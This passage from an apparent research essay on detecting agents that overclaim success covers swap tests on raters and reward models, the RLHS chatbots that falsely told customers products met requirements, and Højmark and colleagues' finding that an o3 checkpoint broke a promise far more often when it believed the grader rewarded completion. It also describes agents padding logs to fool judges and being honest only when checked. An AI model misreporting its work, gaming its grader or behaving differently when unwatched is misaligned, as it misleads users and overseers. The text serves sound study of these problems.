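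Small tests can easily miss a gain. Chance alone can move the difference between the versions by about 20 percentage points in either direction with 50 comparisons of each, and by about 7 with 400.

The developer should also test a report with an omission and an over-hedged report, since raters can learn to distrust good news. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a study in which researchers trained a model to give correct true-or-false verdicts instead of agreeing with the user. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. If a run did migrate all ten modules, the plain "all done" report should therefore score at least as high as a hesitant one.

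Comparing raters' preferences between real false successes and honest failures would be easier, but those runs differ in more than their reports. In Advani's tests, model judges rated honest failures worse than false successes. He attributes this to the amount of activity in the log, because the judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion whether or not the calls had changed anything. If he is right, the accurate closing messages may not be why the honest runs were rated lower. Swapping the closing message while keeping the calls the same can settle this.

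### The same swap in the reward model

Next, the developer gives the same pairs to the reward model, which scores each version. This lets the developer test thousands of pairs without paying raters. The scores no longer favor overclaiming if the overclaiming version scores no higher than the accurate one on any kind of task.

An average over all tasks can hide the tasks where overclaiming still gains points. Suppose an overclaim loses one point on 90% of tasks and gains two points on the other 10%. The average is a loss of 0.7 points, but the policy receives the task as input, so it can learn to overclaim only on that 10%.

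The developer should also do the reverse, keeping the report fixed and changing the evidence. If "all done" gets the same score with a diff of seven modules as with a diff of ten, the reward model isn't using the diff. Without this second test, a reward model whose scores depended on neither the report nor the evidence would appear to pass.

If the labels pass and the reward model fails, more careful raters won't help. The reward model probably either doesn't receive the evidence, as in the message-only case described earlier, or has amplified a small bias in its training data.

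Both tests need to be repeated as the policy improves, because a judge that passes the swap test on the current agent could fail it on a later one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that three model judges, asked whether agents' code was correct, wrongly accepted an average of 37% to 61% of the attempts that failed their tests, and that these rates were higher for stronger agents. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and a judge's rate of false acceptance was between 0.85 and 0.90, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Faulty tests could have produced this pattern by failing good code from strong agents. But the correlations hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for an adjudicator's view of which test results were wrong. The adjudicator may share the judges' biases, so this doesn't fully rule out faulty tests as the explanation.

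### A precedent from studies of style

Researchers have already used this kind of swap to measure other biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models (reward models and model judges) give too much credit to five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and made pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. In a vagueness pair, one answer might say that exercise reduces a certain kind of body fat, while the other says only that exercise helps with weight and supports health.

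A language model wrote the exaggerated versions, and rewriting can change more than the intended feature. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite each exaggerated answer back into a plain one, and compared the two rewritten answers instead of using the original, so both showed the effects of rewriting. A developer who swaps agent reports should do the same, because an honest original would differ from a machine-written overclaim in tone and length as well as truth.

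Three people judged each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated each model's skew, which is how often it prefers the exaggerated answer, and its miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, and three model judges.

The models preferred the exaggerated answer in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with people in about 40%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The model judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

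The training data was part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A slight bias in the labels can apparently become much stronger in the reward model, so it is worth testing the scores even when the labels look almost clean.

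To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

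| Feature | Change in miscalibration, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The two increases came from overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was slightly weaker. Training on the new pairs lowered both, leaving them below the human level. Similarly, if a confident report loses in every new training pair, the reward model may learn to penalize confidence even when the agent finished the job.

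With agent reports, a developer can build better correction pairs than Bharadwaj and colleagues did. They added the feature to an answer that was already worse, so their pairs differed in quality as well as style. A developer can attach two reports to the same work, with the accurate one as the winner, and balance these pairs with others in which a plain report of complete success wins over a hesitant one. The developer can also use the records, rather than a human majority, to decide which report is accurate.

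After the correction, the reward models still disagreed with people on about a third of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with them, so their study can't show how much of the improvement would have carried over to a model's answers.

### Training with and without evidence

The third test compares trained agents. The developer takes copies of one starting model and trains them on the same tasks, with the same number of labels and the same algorithm:

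- For the first copy, neither the raters nor the reward model see outcome evidence.
- For the second, the raters see it but the reward model doesn't.
- For the third, both see it.

The second copy shows whether better labels help on their own. The earlier calculation suggests they won't help much, because a reward model that reads only messages gives the same score to true and false "all done" reports.

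The developer then counts false claims and omissions in each copy's reports, for example with OverclaimBench. The developer should also run the same test on the starting model. Without that baseline, a difference between the copies doesn't show whether training with evidence made one better or training without evidence made the other worse.

Some of the test tasks should be ones that the agent has no reason to expect anyone to check, even though the developer must check them to count overclaims. One way to do this is to pick a kind of task where evidence can show whether the agent did what it claimed, and never use that evidence in training. If the task is reviewing a folder of documents, for example, the developer would use the logs of opened files only for the final count.

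| False claims on checked tasks, compared with training without evidence | False claims on unchecked tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Fewer | The reward has gone, and accurate reporting has spread beyond the checks |
| Fewer | About the same | The agent reports accurately only on the kinds of task that developers check |
| Fewer | More | Overclaiming has moved to tasks where it still pays |
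| About the same | About the same | The evidence isn't affecting the reward, or the habit comes from earlier training |

A fair comparison gives every copy the same opportunities to overclaim. If evidence also makes one copy better at the work, that copy will leave fewer runs incomplete, and those will be the harder ones. Starting each test after a known failure, as *Failure-Transparent Agents* does, avoids this problem. The developer needs about 360 failed runs from each copy to reliably detect a fall in false claims from 40% to 30%. The developer also needs several training runs of each kind, because two training runs with the same settings can produce copies with different habits.

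### Advice judged after the outcome

The closest published experiment to this comparison is *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Liang and colleagues who labelled the robot videos, trained advice-giving chatbots on preferences that raters gave either straight after a conversation or after seeing the outcomes of the advice. A language model simulated those outcomes.

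The chatbots advised customers in three settings: online shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer chose between three options. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each option, such as a television's resolution, with some entries marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wanted the lowest price.

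A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two competing stores, decided what to buy, and then judged which store had served it better. With immediate feedback, it judged the stores knowing only what the chatbots had told it. With partial hindsight, it first found out whether the product it had bought met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it judged them with full information.

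For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 preferences and used them to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then measured how well customers did, which they called true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scores 1. The researchers compared true utility with the simulated customers' satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

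These are the shop results for Llama-2-7B. PPO is a training algorithm that uses a reward model, unlike direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
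| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. True utility averaged −0.71, which means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied until they found out. In one conversation, the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. In the restaurant and course settings, true utility also fell under immediate feedback and rose under hindsight.

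Some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside training. Liang and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B chatbot only on shopping, then gave it general tests for made-up facts. It averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback. This is mild evidence for the best outcome in the training comparison, where accurate reporting spreads to tasks that nobody checked.

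### What real customers thought

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B chatbot on 200 people, who each shopped for one product. Participants asked about features and prices, received answers the chatbot had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

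| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for preference labels. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, so a developer could not tell from the ratings which one was misleading users. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these early ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out.

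In a separate check on the simulated raters, 30 people judged each of ten shopping scenarios. The majority preferred the same store as Llama-3.1-70B in all ten, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the agreement gives some reason to think the training labels resembled human ones.

### Why simulated outcomes can be enough

Liang and colleagues' theorem concerns a rater who sees only some of the consequences of a piece of advice. It assumes that the rater chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula, that each step's value has fixed upper and lower limits, and that later steps count for less than earlier ones. Under these assumptions, the more steps the rater sees, the closer their choice probabilities get to those of someone who saw the whole future. Each extra step shrinks the largest possible error by a constant factor. If each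 step counts for 90% as much as the one before, for example, the reduction is 10% per step.

The result is fairly intuitive, since what the rater hasn't seen happens later and counts for less. It doesn't show that the trained chatbot will be honest, and it assumes the rater can recognise a good outcome. An agent's user might watch a deployed program run for a month without noticing a security hole.

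The theorem also doesn't explain why simulated outcomes work, so Liang and colleagues argue for that separately. A chatbot can influence a rater's prediction of whether a television will turn out to be suitable by describing it differently, but it can't influence an outcome supplied by a simulator that doesn't read the conversation. Even if the simulator is wrong, the chatbot gains nothing by lying. The results support this. Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than Llama-3.1-70B, but true utility was still positive, at 0.12 instead of 0.18.

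This suggests that, for grounded labels, independence from the agent's report matters more than perfect accuracy. A test suite with some random errors can still remove much of the reward for overclaiming, whereas the agent's own summary of the test results can't, even if such summaries are usually accurate.

Partial hindsight still left a way to mislead customers. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight falsely told the customer that the $950 one was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. Partial hindsight covers only the product that the customer buys. A rater would learn that the $950 dishwasher had the right racks but nothing about the cheaper one, and so would have no reason to mark the chatbot down.

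### How far the result carries over to agents

RLHS supports the main prediction that the same model becomes more or less misleading depending on what the rater knows when giving the label. But its setup differs from agent training in several ways. Models supplied all the training preferences, and the chatbots had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The advice was short, and a table contained the right answer to every question.

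The chatbots also described products, not their own work. A chatbot's only output is advice, so a false statement directly harms the customer and lowers the outcome score. An agent can do good work and then misreport it, and the outcome label won't penalise the misreporting unless somebody also scores the report. Liang and colleagues measured purchases rather than false statements, so we also don't know how much honesty changed.

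No published experiment seems to have trained agents on preference labels from people who could see outcome evidence, and then measured whether the agents' reports became more accurate. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) comes closest among later work, although its reward comes from checking claims rather than from human preferences. It trains customer-support agents to answer as human operators would. The operators sometimes state facts the agent cannot know, so an agent that earns credit for repeating them learns to make things up.

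The researchers therefore split the operator's reply into claims and gave credit only for those supported by the agent's own sources, such as a knowledge base or the results of its tool calls. They also scored how well the evidence supported the claims in the agent's answer. Restricting credit this way lowered the rate of unsupported claims. To discourage agents from avoiding the question, the researchers reduced the reward for some outcomes other than a written answer if another attempt at the same request had produced a better-scoring answer. These results are encouraging for scoring claims against records, but the agents were answering customers' questions, not reporting on their own long tasks.

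### Rewards that the evidence doesn't reach

An agent can pass the swap test on claims about modules and tests and still gain from claims that no evidence covers, such as "the new code will be easier to maintain". The coverage threshold from the previous section applies to these claims. The developer can run the swap on them separately by adding one to an otherwise accurate report. If the score goes up, agents will learn to add such claims.

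The developer should also include a vague report of Run A's work in the swap, and the reward model should score it below the accurate one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong, and the reward models in their study favoured vague answers more than people did. Penalties for false claims can push agents further toward vagueness.

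Agents can also do work mainly for the rater to see. If judges take a long log as a sign of success, as Advani believes, an agent can raise its score by running the same tests five times or opening files it doesn't need. This is a form of overjustification when it takes time that the user would rather the agent spent on the task. The developer can test for it by adding pointless steps to the log, without changing the final code or the report, and checking that the score doesn't rise.

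A log with extra steps won't reveal an agent that chooses its work according to what raters can see. Suppose the evidence for a migration includes the number of modules converted but not the program's speed. An agent might quickly convert all ten modules and leave the program twice as slow, and its report on the modules could still be completely accurate. To catch this, the developer needs to measure a few qualities that never affect the reward and check whether they get worse during training.

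### Candour that depends on an expected check

An agent that reports accurately because it expects someone to check is the hardest case to detect, since on checked tasks it behaves exactly like an agent that reports accurately everywhere. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a method for telling such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader (whatever scores its output, such as a reward model or a set of tests) rewards.

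The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that stated as fact what graders and other parties prefer. The documents didn't show how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't copy an example. Just telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

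They trained one copy of each model on documents describing a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If the first copy uses the grader's style more often than chance would explain, and the second copy switches style with the grader, the model is following the grader. The documents need to describe the users' preference because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that users prefer the same style.

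To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please either the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader. They think they hadn't trained this version thoroughly enough.

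They then tested four checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favoured the grader's preferences more strongly when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed much less over the run.

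For the honesty test, one version of the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other version reversed this. The model then received a coding task in which a supervisor made it promise not to use a certain editing tool. It couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
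|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. Before the late checkpoint had read any of the documents, it broke its promise at a rate close to the 87%, so it behaved much as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion.

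Højmark and colleagues list several limits. The evidence of a trend comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that users received. Breaking a promise also isn't the same as misreporting one's work, although in one example the model didn't disclose the broken promise either.

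### What this means for grounded labels

Nobody trained these checkpoints on grounded labels, so the study doesn't show that such labels fail. One result is encouraging, because the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If a grader rewards accurate reports, a model that follows its grader will presumably report accurately for as long as it believes that accuracy is rewarded.

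But the model may stop reporting honestly when it believes that nobody is checking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the same researchers' work, points out that a model could behave badly where grading is absent even if the grader had been perfect. Better evidence, more careful raters and a reward model with complete information don't remove this risk, because they only improve the grading. A low rate of false claims on checked tasks is therefore weak evidence about unchecked tasks, so the developer needs to include those in the training comparison.

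A capable model might suspect that somebody is looking at the unchecked tasks too, so those tasks may not be enough. The developer could then adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues. One copy of the agent would train on documents describing a company that compares every report with the logs, and the other on documents describing a company that never does. Both sets of documents should make clear that the company wants accurate reports. Otherwise, the second copy might make false claims because it thinks the company doesn't care about accuracy, rather than because its reports go unchecked.

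If the two copies make false claims at the same rate on the same tasks, that suggests the agent's honesty doesn't depend on checks. It could also mean that the documents didn't change what the agent believes. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a model may recall an implanted fact when asked directly but fail to use it in a complex task. Before trusting a finding of "no difference", the developer should run the same test on an agent deliberately trained to overclaim when nobody is checking, to confirm that the method detects the overclaiming.
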